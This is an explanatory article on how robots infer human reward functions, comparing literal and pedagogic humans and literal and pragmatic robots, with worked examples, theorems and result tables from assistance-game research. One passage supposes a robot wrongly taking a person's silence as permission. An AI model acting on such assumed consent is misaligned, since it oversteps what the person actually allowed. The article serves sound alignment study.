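# Mismatched reasoning depth between humans who teach and robots that interpret them

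## Literal and pedagogic behaviour, and the robot that interprets it

A robot that acts on a person's behalf needs a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or course of action by how much the person wants it. These functions are hard to write by hand. In reward inference, the robot instead observes the person's behaviour and works out which of a set of candidate reward functions she is pursuing.

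To infer what a person wants from her actions, a robot needs some model of how her wishes produce them. She may be literal, simply getting on with her task, or pedagogic, aware that the robot is learning from her and choosing actions that make her wishes plain. The same action can support different conclusions under the two models, so a robot that assumes the wrong one can misjudge what she wants. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, treated this as a question of safety. Because a robot often cannot know which kind of person it is dealing with, they asked which mistake does less damage.

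### Reward inference

Most methods start from a person who usually, though not always, does what is best by her own lights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that she picks option c when her reward function is r as

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that was open to her. The number β measures how reliably she goes for the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If one of two options is worth a point more than the other, she takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and as β grows without limit she stops taking the worse one altogether. Two options of equal value get equal probability whatever β is. Researchers in AI and robotics call this Boltzmann rationality. It is a common case of the Luce choice rule, which psychologists and econometricians use to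 describe human choices.

The robot runs the rule backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The robot begins with a prior P(r), its degree of belief in each candidate reward function before the human acts. It multiplies each prior by the probability that someone with that reward function would have done what she did, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives its posterior beliefs. When she takes several steps in a row, it multiplies their probabilities together.

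The robot's inference depends as much on what the person could have done as on what she did. If she compares two trajectories, the alternatives are explicit. If she demonstrates a task, the alternatives are all the trajectories she might have demonstrated. Inferring reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Jeon, Milli and Dragan extend this approach to less obvious signals, such as pushing a robot arm to correct it or pressing the off switch, where the alternative was to let the robot continue.

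Nothing in these formulas refers to an observer. The person they describe would act in just the same way in an empty room.

### Why an assistance game gives her a reason to teach

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), argued that this picture fails once the robot is there to help. They described the situation as a two-player game in which the human and the robot share a single payoff. The payoff depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over it. Researchers now mostly call this an assistance game, though the name CIRL is still used.

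A robot that shares a person's payoff should help her get what she wants without adopting her desires. If it sees her reach for coffee every morning, it should end up bringing her coffee, not wanting any itself.

The simplest assistance game lasts one round. As formulated in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human observes θ and acts, the assistant sees her action but not θ and responds, and both receive the same reward. Her action therefore affects the reward directly and also provides the assistant's only evidence about θ.

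In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best action for a human's own output differs from the best action for teaching the robot. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. She first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If only her own output counted, she should make two staples, which are worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes she considers only her own output learns from two staples merely that θ is below 0.5. It takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the same robot would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her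 own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

Over both phases, two staples give her 92(1 − θ), two paperclips give her 92θ, and one of each gives her 51. One of each is therefore the best choice for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The human teaches because a better-informed robot produces more of what she wants, not because the payoff rewards teaching itself. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) stress this point in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* when they contrast their model with earlier psychological ones, in which the teacher's only aim is to inform the learner. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people act on this reason to teach.

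### Four agents and the levels between them

Milli and Dragan reduce the possibilities to two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- The literal human, H₀, acts with some noise to get what she wants and ignores what an observer will infer.
- The literal robot, R₀, infers the reward on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human, H₁, chooses actions partly because they inform a literal robot about what she wants.
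- The pragmatic robot, R₁, infers the reward on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan call R₁ the "pedagogic robot", which is slightly confusing because it does no teaching. "Pragmatic" is Fisac and colleagues' term, which they took from the study of language. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, illustrate the linguistic idea with a friend who says they ate "some of the pizza". This is consistent with having eaten all of it, but you still expect some to be left, because a friend who had finished it and wanted to inform you would have said so. The pragmatic robot reasons about actions in the same way, by considering what the human would have done if she had wanted to tell it something else.

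The numbers record reasoning depth, that is, how many rounds of "she thinks that I think" an agent's behaviour or interpretation contains. Two rules generate the whole sequence from any starting human H₀:

Rₖ = best response to Hₖ

Hₖ₊₁ = improving response to Rₖ

U(H, R) is the payoff that a human policy H and a robot policy R earn together. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions or, in the robot's case, for drawing conclusions. The best response to Hₖ is the robot policy that earns the most with it, so U(Hₖ, Rₖ) ≥ U(Hₖ, R) for every robot policy R. An improving response is a much weaker requirement on the human, whose new policy only has to do at least as well with the current robot as her previous one did, so U(Hₖ₊₁, Rₖ) ≥ U(Hₖ, Rₖ). Milli and Dragan deliberately set different standards for the two players. An engineer can program a robot to optimise against a given model of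 the human, but people can't be relied on to find the most informative demonstration, and the weaker condition allows for many kinds of human irrationality.

The payoff U can be either the reward the pair collects or the accuracy of the robot's inference. If U is accuracy, the robot's best response is to apply Bayes' rule with Hₖ as its model of the human and name the candidate with the highest posterior.

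Robot k therefore matches human k. The literal robot (R₀) is right about the literal human (H₀), and the pragmatic robot (R₁) is right about the pedagogic human (H₁). H₀ with R₁ and H₁ with R₀ are mismatches, because the robot interprets at a different depth from the one at which the human acts. Matching requires only that the robot be right about the human. The pedagogic human assumes that the robot is literal, so she is wrong about the robot when matched with R₁ and right about it when mismatched with R₀.

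Milli and Dragan twice describe the pragmatic robot as assuming the human is literal, once in their theoretical definitions and once in the models for their experiment. Both are misprints, since the formula beside each uses the pedagogic human's probabilities and their introduction describes the robot correctly. The numbering of agents can also confuse readers, because Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, count humans and robots in a single sequence, H0, R1, H2, R3, so their R1 is the literal robot and their R3 is the pragmatic one.

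The sequence has no natural end, since a human could teach a pragmatic robot, a robot could expect her to, and so on. Fisac and colleagues avoid the regress by looking for a fixed point, a way of acting and a way of interpreting that each already take the other into account. Ho and colleagues, in the 2020 paper on communicative demonstrations, stop after a few levels, reasoning that those levels provide most of the predictive power of such hierarchies. The argument over literal and pragmatic robots mostly concerns levels 0 and 1.

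The definition of the pedagogic human also leaves open how hard she tries. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a conference paper of 2016 that appeared as a preprint ten years later, give a formula for it. The probability that she shows demonstration d, when her reward function is r, is

P(d | r) ∝ (literal robot's posterior for r after d)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the demonstrations that teach best. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she becomes more likely to choose the most informative demonstration. In a lesson on even numbers, for example, the sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random draws with replacement, but a pupil who saw the first would probably conclude that the lesson was about the number 2. This teacher cares only about what the learner comes to believe. In the model for Milli and Dragan's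 experiment, the human also cares about her own score. She adds to the ordinary reward a bonus proportional to the rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function, so she gives up ordinary reward to teach only when the bonus she gains is larger.

### Grass and pavement

This example is adapted from a figure in Milli and Dragan's paper. A robot is trying to infer whether its owner allows walking on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and it assigns a probability of one half to the grass being allowed too. It then watches her cross the garden once. Nobody walks on the grass when it is forbidden. When it is allowed, a literal walker has no preference and uses it half the time, while a pedagogic walker uses it nine times in ten, because only walking on the grass can show the robot that it is allowed.

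In the original figure, the pedagogic walker always uses the grass when it is allowed. The adaptation has her occasionally take the pavement instead, so that a walk on the pavement never makes the pragmatic robot completely certain that the grass is forbidden. With the original numbers, the robot would rule out "allowed" after one such walk. If she then stepped onto the grass, Bayes' rule would give no result, because the robot would have seen something it considered impossible. The nine-in-ten figure also follows from the formula of Ho and colleagues with α = 2. The literal robot believes "allowed" with probability 1 after a walk on grass and 1/3 after a walk on pavement, as the next paragraph shows. Squaring these gives 1 and 1/9, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 9/10 and 1/10.

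Suppose she takes the pavement. The literal robot reasons that this happens half the time if grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden. Its posterior for "allowed" is

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

The pragmatic robot puts one tenth where the literal robot put one half:

(1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/11.

A walk on the grass would have settled the question for both robots, so they differ only in how they interpret a walk on the pavement. The table compares their beliefs with the correct ones for each kind of walker.

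| After a walk on the pavement | Correct probability of "allowed" | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/11 |
| Pedagogic human | 1/11 | 1/3 | 1/11 |

The pragmatic robot infers too much from a literal human's behaviour. Suppose there are 400 gardens, each with a literal owner, and half allow walking on the grass. The owners take the pavement in 300 of the gardens, 100 of which allow walking on the grass. The pragmatic robot would estimate that only about 27 of those 300 do. It assumes that an owner would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, but the literal owners weren't trying to communicate anything.

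A literal robot makes the opposite error with a pedagogic human. Among 400 pedagogic owners, 220 take the pavement, and only 20 of those have gardens where grass is allowed. The literal robot expects about 73 such gardens among the 220. An owner's choice of the pavement is strong evidence that the grass is off limits, but the robot treats it as weak evidence. The robot would not become more confident if it assumed that a literal walker chose more carefully. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when an action is optimal under two candidate rewards, a literal robot cannot become certain of either one, however rational it takes the human to be. With the even prior and the two equally good routes of this example, their formula limits the robot's confidence in "forbidden" to 2/3, which it has already reached.

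Both robots think "forbidden" is more likely, and would choose it in all four pairings if they had to give one answer. Their difference in confidence matters when they have to act. Suppose a shortcut over the lawn gains the robot 10 points if grass is allowed and loses it 2 if grass is forbidden. If the robot believes there is a 1/3 chance that grass is allowed, the shortcut is worth 2 points on average and the robot takes it. If it believes the chance is 1/11, the shortcut is worth about −0.9 points and the robot stays on the pavement. Too much inference makes the robot overcautious here, but in other cases it can make a robot dangerously permissive. For example, a robot might take a person's silence as permission because it wrongly assumes she would have spoken up if she minded.

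Repetition widens the gap. If the owner takes the pavement three times, choosing afresh each time, the literal robot's belief in "allowed" falls to 1/9 and the pragmatic robot's to 1/1,001. If the owner is literal, 1/9 is correct, and the pragmatic robot's belief will be too low by a factor of more than a hundred until she happens to step on the grass. The correct belief for a pedagogic owner is 1/1,001, so the literal robot still has considerable doubt about something she has made plain three times. Which robot is the better choice when the owner's type is unknown can't be determined from these figures, since it depends on the reward from each pairing and on how often people teach.

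## The case for assuming that the human is teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that people in assistance games have a reason to teach the robot. If people generally do better by departing from their best solo performance, a robot that interprets their actions as solo performance has the wrong model of its most skilful users.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide an apprenticeship into a learning phase, in which the human gives demonstrations, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. If the human demonstrates as an expert acting alone would, the robot's best response is to use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and then act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. The theorem behind this argument states only that there are games in which the human's best response to that robot differs from the expert demonstration, which is a weaker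 claim than "generally" suggests. The game of paperclips and staples proves the theorem, since one example is enough. How many real tasks resemble this game is an open question, but its main features are common: the human gives up a little reward on her own action, and the robot applies what it learned at a much larger scale.

They also tried the idea on a navigation task with a simulated human. She steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then started from a random square and moved by itself. Rewards depended on closeness to 3 or 10 landmarks. In one condition she maximised her own reward. In the other she chose the path τ that maximised

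φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is her reward for the path. In the second, φ(τ) measures how much of each landmark the path takes in, and φ_θ is the average measurement the robot would expect from someone with her reward function. η sets how much reward she gives up to make the two agree. In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The teacher also visited a second good area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's, and its estimate of the reward function was closer to the truth.

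The robot in this experiment was always literal, so the better result came from a mismatched pair, a human who taught and a robot that didn't expect to be taught. The result supports the claim that people have a reason to teach, but it can't be evidence that a robot gains by expecting them to. The paperclip game has the same limitation, because the whole gain there comes from the human's teaching. After seeing the human make two staples, a pragmatic robot would put the average θ at about 0.22 and a literal robot would put it at 0.25, but both would make 90 staples. After seeing one of each, both would make 50 of each.

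Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still advise designers to expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly. They add that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs, and cite an investigation of the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

### Why a matched pair never loses by going deeper

The robot's reason to follow her up a level comes from the definitions of the two kinds of response. Put together, they give

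U(Hₖ₊₁, Rₖ₊₁) ≥ U(Hₖ₊₁, Rₖ) ≥ U(Hₖ, Rₖ)

The right inequality restates the definition of an improving response, and the left inequality restates the definition of a best response. So when both members of a pair go up a level, the pair does at least as well as before. Milli and Dragan's theorem ranking the four pairings uses the same two steps.

In the garden example, replacing a literal robot with a pragmatic one can raise or lower the score, depending on the owner. Counting only the shortcut across the lawn, the robot gets 10 points for taking it if grass is allowed and −2 if it is forbidden. The literal robot always takes the shortcut, which earns 4 points on average with either kind of owner. The pragmatic robot takes it only if it has seen the owner walk on the grass. It averages 4.5 points with a pedagogic owner, who walks there in 45% of gardens, but only 2.5 with a literal owner, who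 does so in 25%. The inequalities don't rule out this loss, because they only compare pairs in which the human reasons at least as deeply as the robot.

The argument extends beyond level 1. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher and a learner who keep adjusting to each other. The learner's belief in a hypothesis becomes proportional to its prior times the probability that the teacher would give this example for it. The teacher's probability of giving an example becomes proportional to the learner's belief in the right hypothesis after seeing it, times any prior preference for that example. The fixed point is a pair of policies that neither update changes. If the literal walker is the starting point in the garden, an owner who allows grass takes the pavement half the time, then 1/4, then 1/6, while the robot's belief in "allowed" after seeing her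 on the pavement falls from 1/3 to 1/5 to 1/7. In the limit she takes the pavement only if grass is forbidden, and the robot is always right. Yang and colleagues work through the same two-by-two case from a slightly different start, in which the learner is right with probability 2/3 after one round and 1 in the limit. They prove that, with even priors and as many examples as hypotheses, success is perfect exactly when there is only one way to pair every hypothesis with a different example consistent with it. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) shows that the updates converge for any finite set of examples and hypotheses and that, at least when the two sets are the same size, a small change in the starting probabilities moves the end point only slightly. That helps two partners who disagree a little about what the examples mean, but not if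 one of them never starts the updates.

### Computing the teacher and the robot together

Fisac and colleagues, in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, apply this kind of fixed point to assistance games. Their central quantity is Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ), the total reward the pair can expect if the world is in state s, the robot's belief about the human's objective is b, she takes action a_H, the robot takes action a_R, and her true objective is θ. In each turn, she sees the robot's action before choosing her own. They also assume that she can infer the robot's belief from its behavior, and they treat her errors in doing so as part of the noise in her choices.

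Her choice follows the Boltzmann rule, with Q in place of the ordinary reward:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

This substitution is what makes her pedagogic. An action that leaves the robot with the wrong idea leads to less reward later, so its Q is lower and she is less likely to take it. The robot then updates its belief on the assumption that she chose in this way:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

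The robot picks the action with the highest Q when averaged over the objectives it considers possible and the human's likely replies. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next turn, and that value depends on the updated belief b′.

These definitions are circular because the updated belief depends on her choice probabilities, which depend on Q, which depends on the updated belief. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from its last turn, after which there is no reward left for the robot's belief to affect. At each earlier turn, the program searches for values of Q and a belief-update rule that are consistent with each other.

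There can be more than one such solution. If a person can press a blue button or a red one to ask for a blue or a red object, the natural convention matches the colours. The reverse convention is just as stable if both parties follow it. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out. A robot that computed a different one would misread a cooperative human, even though both reason at the same depth.

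Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cooking task called ChefWorld. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Either partner can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In one scenario, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. When she waits on her second turn, the pragmatic robot reasons that a teacher who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup and the pair finish the dish, whereas the literal robot never works out what she wants.

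She takes the same actions in both versions of this scenario, so the whole gain comes from the robot's interpretation. The robot makes the same kind of inference as in the garden example. It learns from what she didn't do, and it is right only if she would have done it for the other dish.

They then computed success rates with four possible recipes and a robot that began with no favourite:

| Human's reliability | Literal human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
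|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human's choices are so erratic that both pairs do poorly. At β = 2.5, a fairly unreliable teacher with a pragmatic robot does about as well as a perfectly rational literal human with a literal robot. The differences are large, but both columns of the table report matched pairs of simulated agents. The table therefore doesn't show how well a robot does when it wrongly assumes that a literal human is teaching.

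### A faster algorithm and more kinds of human

The earlier method for solving these games treated the human and the robot as a single planner. At each step, the planner chose an action for the robot and a rule specifying what the human would do under each possible objective. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With two ingredients, each partner has three options, including doing nothing, so six recipes give 3⁶ = 729 rules for the human and 2,187 combinations with the robot's actions.

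Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this search. They observed that the human already knows her objective. For any plan the robot might follow, a program can therefore calculate how well each of her actions would turn out and predict what she would do. Only the robot's three actions still have to be searched. They prove that this method still finds the optimal policy.

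The new method cut computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds on a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes. The old method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one solved a task with six in about 0.3 seconds. The idea also improved approximate methods. It raised the average value achieved by a standard tree search from 0.43 to 0.63 on a task with four ingredients and four recipes, using 30,000 samples.

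The change also allows more realistic humans, who need not be perfectly rational. The program only needs a rule that turns the values of the human's actions into probabilities. Malik and colleagues tried Boltzmann choosers, humans who occasionally act at random, and humans with a standing preference for waiting. In all of these models, the values take account of how the robot will respond. A literal human doesn't consider the robot's response when she chooses, so she falls outside this class, but a simpler method can handle her by treating her as part of the robot's surroundings.

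In the solutions, humans sometimes act in ways that would make little sense if they were working alone. In one game the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot begins by preparing meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, because bread or meat could belong to either dish. The robot then infers that she wants a sandwich, since she would otherwise have prepared tomatoes. Across games with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, such pairs made the right dish every time, while pairs of literal humans and literal robots failed in up to half of cases.

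Malik and colleagues also paired each type of simulated human with each type of robot, including the mismatched pairs, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. Each human was either perfectly rational or noisy, and each robot assumed that the human was one or the other. In the first two columns of the table, the robot's assumption about noise is correct. The last column averages over all four combinations of actual and assumed noise.

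| Human | Robot | Rational human | Noisy human | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 100% | 75% | 87% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 74% | 41% | 55% |
| Literal | Literal | 70% | 48% | 56% |

Robots seem to lose less by wrongly assuming that a human is teaching than by wrongly assuming that the human is literal. This is the most useful result in these papers for anyone who wants robots to expect teaching. In the last column, a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal human loses 11 percentage points, while one that mistakes a literal human for a teacher loses only 1. With noisy humans, the losses are 22 and 7 points.

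However, the advantage is less secure than it appears. A literal robot that assumed a perfectly rational human succeeded with 100% of rational teachers and 97% of noisy ones, just as the pragmatic robots did. Its average success rate across all four humans was 76%, compared with 77% for each pragmatic robot. Only the literal robot that expected noise did badly with teachers, so its large loss may be due more to its assumption about noise than to its assumption about depth. Small gaps in the table are also unreliable. On average, no robot can do better with a rational literal human than the literal robot built as the best response to her, yet that robot scored 70% and the pragmatic robot scored 74%. This gap must come from sampling error or from a difference in how the humans broke ties.

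The human's behaviour affected success much more than the robot's did. Averaged over all the robots, teachers succeeded more than 90% of the time, while literal humans succeeded about 70% of the time if they were rational and about 40% if they were noisy.

All of these results, like those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Fisac and colleagues, come from simulated humans. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a virtual pragmatic robot and a virtual literal one. Teams with the pragmatic robot completed more dishes overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The pragmatic robot was clearly better with five possible recipes and about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it.

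The experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that didn't. The pilot therefore can't establish that people teach without such a cue, and the labels may have influenced participants' preferences. But many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly. If that was typical, people were teaching the literal robot too. The paper's main text calls the pilot "very preliminary", while its appendix claims "strong evidence". "Very preliminary" is the better description, because ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds and each game lasted two steps. Larger studies have since tested robots on demonstrations by people.

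### Crossing teachers and learners that train themselves

The designers of the robots discussed so far gave them a model of the human. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, looked for similar benefits in agents that learn by trial and error. Both teacher and learner were artificial. Each controlled a simulated robot arm and had three coloured blocks to arrange, with 35 possible goals such as building a stack, building a pyramid or placing particular blocks close together.

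One demonstration can fit several goals. If the red and green blocks are already together and the teacher moves the blue block over to green, blue may end up close to both, and the learner can't tell which one the teacher had in mind. Moving green away from red and over to blue shows that the goal is to put blue and green together.

To guess the goal of a demonstration, an agent applies Bayes' rule with its own policy for each goal as its model of the demonstrator. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained the four kinds of agent as follows:

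- The naive teacher learns to reach every goal by reinforcement learning.
- The pedagogical teacher does the same, but earns an extra reward whenever it reaches its goal and can also guess that goal correctly from its own trajectory.
- The literal learner watches a demonstration and guesses the goal. The teacher tells it whether the guess was right, and a right guess adds the demonstration to the learner's training data. The learner then attempts the goal it guessed and learns from the attempt.
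- The pragmatic learner does all this and also earns an extra reward when it can guess its own goal from its own trajectory.

The extra reward made the teachers' demonstrations clearer. In 500 situations chosen for their ambiguity, the naive teacher's demonstrations failed to distinguish between two goals 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

The next table gives the results for all four pairings. The first figure in each cell is the share of demonstrations whose goal the learner guessed correctly, and the second is the share of goals it could reach itself.

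| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 31% / 50% | 69% / 91% | 75% / 93% |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 61% / 85% | 76% / 96% | 76% / 97% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 50% / 63% | 79% / 92% | 80% / 95% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69% / 89% | 82% / 97% | 85% / 97% |

Both mismatched pairs did better than the pair of naive teacher and literal learner at every number of demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner correctly guessed twice as many of the naive teacher's goals as the literal learner did, and it did better with the naive teacher than the literal learner did with the pedagogical teacher. At first sight, a learner loses nothing by expecting teaching, even when the teacher isn't trying to teach.

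Milli and Dragan, though, use "pragmatic" differently, for a robot that models the human as choosing her actions to inform it. This learner instead interprets every demonstration by what it would have done itself, and the extra reward makes its own behaviour more distinctive from one goal to the next. It has no model of the teacher, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge, nor does the teacher model the learner. Pairing a naive teacher with a pragmatic learner therefore doesn't test what happens when a robot wrongly assumes that it is being taught.

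The figures for longer training fit this reading. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal from a naive teacher, the pragmatic learner guessed goals about as well as the literal one, 76% against 75%. With a pedagogical teacher, it kept a lead of nearly 5 percentage points. The extra reward seems to help a learner use scarce data better with either teacher, but after longer training it improves goal guessing only when the demonstrations are informative.

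A smaller task shows why the teacher matters so much. An agent draws two coloured balls in order. Orange then pink achieves both goal 1 and goal 2, while pink then orange achieves only goal 1. To demonstrate goal 1, the naive teacher sometimes uses one sequence and sometimes the other. When it drew orange then pink, the learner couldn't tell which goal it meant. The pedagogical teacher avoids this ambiguity by always drawing pink first for goal 1. By the end, the pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner guessed correctly and reached every goal, and they mastered the goals twice as fast as the naive teacher and literal learner.

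## The case for assuming that the human is acting literally

A pragmatic robot, which expects the human to teach it, does well with a teacher, but not everyone teaches. Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with someone who isn't teaching. They conclude that it may be safer to build literal robots.

### The theorem and its proof

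Milli and Dragan's theorem puts the four pairings of human and robot in order. In any game in which the two share one payoff U,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has one step for each inequality, and each step uses a different assumption:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human. No other robot earns more with her, so the literal robot doesn't either.
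2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic human is an improving response to the literal robot. With that robot, her teaching earns at least as much as literal behaviour would.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best response to the literal human.

The argument for going deeper used only the first two steps. The third puts the pragmatic robot with the literal human at the bottom.

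The proof is short because most of it follows directly from the definitions. It requires no assumption about the task, and it holds for any two neighbouring levels, k and k + 1. If a person might be at level 1 or level 2, the same argument favours the level 1 robot, which is the pragmatic one. So the theorem favours the shallower of two neighbouring robots, which is the literal robot only when the choice is between levels 0 and 1.

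The cost of this generality is that the theorem gives no sizes. Any of the three gaps may be large, small or zero.

### The four pairings in the garden

The garden example shows how the gaps can differ. After a walk on the pavement, the literal robot assigns "allowed" a probability of 1/3, and the pragmatic robot assigns it 1/11.

A natural way to score such beliefs is log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the robot gave to the truth. The unit is the nat. A robot that is certain and right loses nothing, and one that ignores the owner and stays at one half loses ln 2, or 0.693. A walk on the grass costs neither robot anything, since both are then certain and right. For a literal owner and a pragmatic robot, the expected loss is

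1/4 × ln 11 + 1/2 × ln 1.1 = 0.647.

The first term covers the quarter of owners who allow grass but take the pavement, and the second covers the half who forbid grass. With pedagogic owners, the first group shrinks from a quarter to a twentieth. The table gives three payoffs for each of the four pairings: the loss, how often the robot's best guess is right, and its average score from the shortcut across the lawn.

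| Human | Robot | Expected log loss (nats) | Correct guesses | Points from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0.168 | 95% | 4.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.258 | 95% | 4.0 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.477 | 75% | 4.0 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.647 | 75% | 2.5 |

All three columns follow the theorem's order, but a designer would draw different conclusions from them. If only the best guess counts, the choice of robot makes no difference. With log loss, the pragmatic robot watching a literal owner does only slightly better than a robot that ignores her.

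### The worst case and the break-even point

Milli and Dragan read the theorem as showing that "misspecification is worse one way than the other". This is true of the payoffs, but the two mismatches differ in the human as well as in the robot. In the garden, their payoffs differ by 0.39 nats. About 0.22 of that comes from replacing a pedagogic owner with a literal one while the robot stays literal. Only the remaining 0.17 comes from using the wrong robot with a literal owner. A designer can choose the robot but usually can't choose the owner, so it is more useful to compare two robots facing the same person. Steps 1 and 3 of the proof show that the robot that matches the person does best.

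The theorem does show that the literal robot has the better worst case. Both robots do at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one, so the worst case for both is the literal human, with whom the literal robot does better. No robot of any kind can guarantee more than the literal robot, because none earns more with a literal human. This is a strong result for a designer who cares only about the worst case, but it doesn't account for how likely that case is or how much the designer gives up in other cases to guard against it.

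Suppose instead that the designer thinks the human is pedagogic with probability p and wants the best average result. Two quantities then matter:

L = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁), what the pragmatic robot loses with a literal human

G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀), what the pragmatic robot gains with a pedagogic human

The pragmatic robot is better on average when pG > (1 − p)L, which means when p is greater than

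p* = L / (L + G).

The theorem guarantees that neither L nor G is negative, but it doesn't determine which is larger, so the break-even probability p* can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With log loss in the garden, L is 0.170 and G is 0.090, which gives p* = 0.65. The designer should use the literal robot unless at least about two in three owners are teaching.

The break-even probability depends on the stakes. With the shortcut, L is 1.5 points and G is 0.5, so the break-even probability is 0.75. If the penalty for walking on forbidden grass is c points instead of 2, for any c between 1 and 5, the literal robot still always takes the shortcut, the pragmatic robot takes it only after seeing the owner on the grass, and the break-even probability is (5 − c)/4. At c = 4 it is 0.25. At c = 4.9 it is 0.025, because the literal robot averages 2.55 points with either owner, while the pragmatic robot averages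 2.5 with a literal owner and 4.5 with a pedagogic one. A designer who looked only at the worst case would still choose the literal robot, even though it averages only 0.05 points more with a literal owner and 1.95 fewer with a pedagogic one.

The simulated cooking games of Malik and colleagues show the same split. Their average success rates follow the theorem's order, yet the pragmatic robot would be the better choice if as few as one human in ten were teaching. For noisy humans whose noise the robot modelled correctly, the pragmatic robot would be better if more than 24% were teaching. The differences in success rate behind these figures are uncertain, but results can clearly follow the theorem's order without favouring the literal robot.

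*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) provides some evidence from people's use of language. It compared artificial listeners that inferred rewards from what participants said. The pragmatic listeners did significantly better than the literal one, mainly when people gave instructions. The experimenters tried settings from 1 to 10 for how carefully the speaker was assumed to choose her words, and kept 3 because it worked best. The pragmatic listeners therefore had a model fitted to the people they were interpreting, and the theorem also implies that pragmatic listeners do better under that condition.

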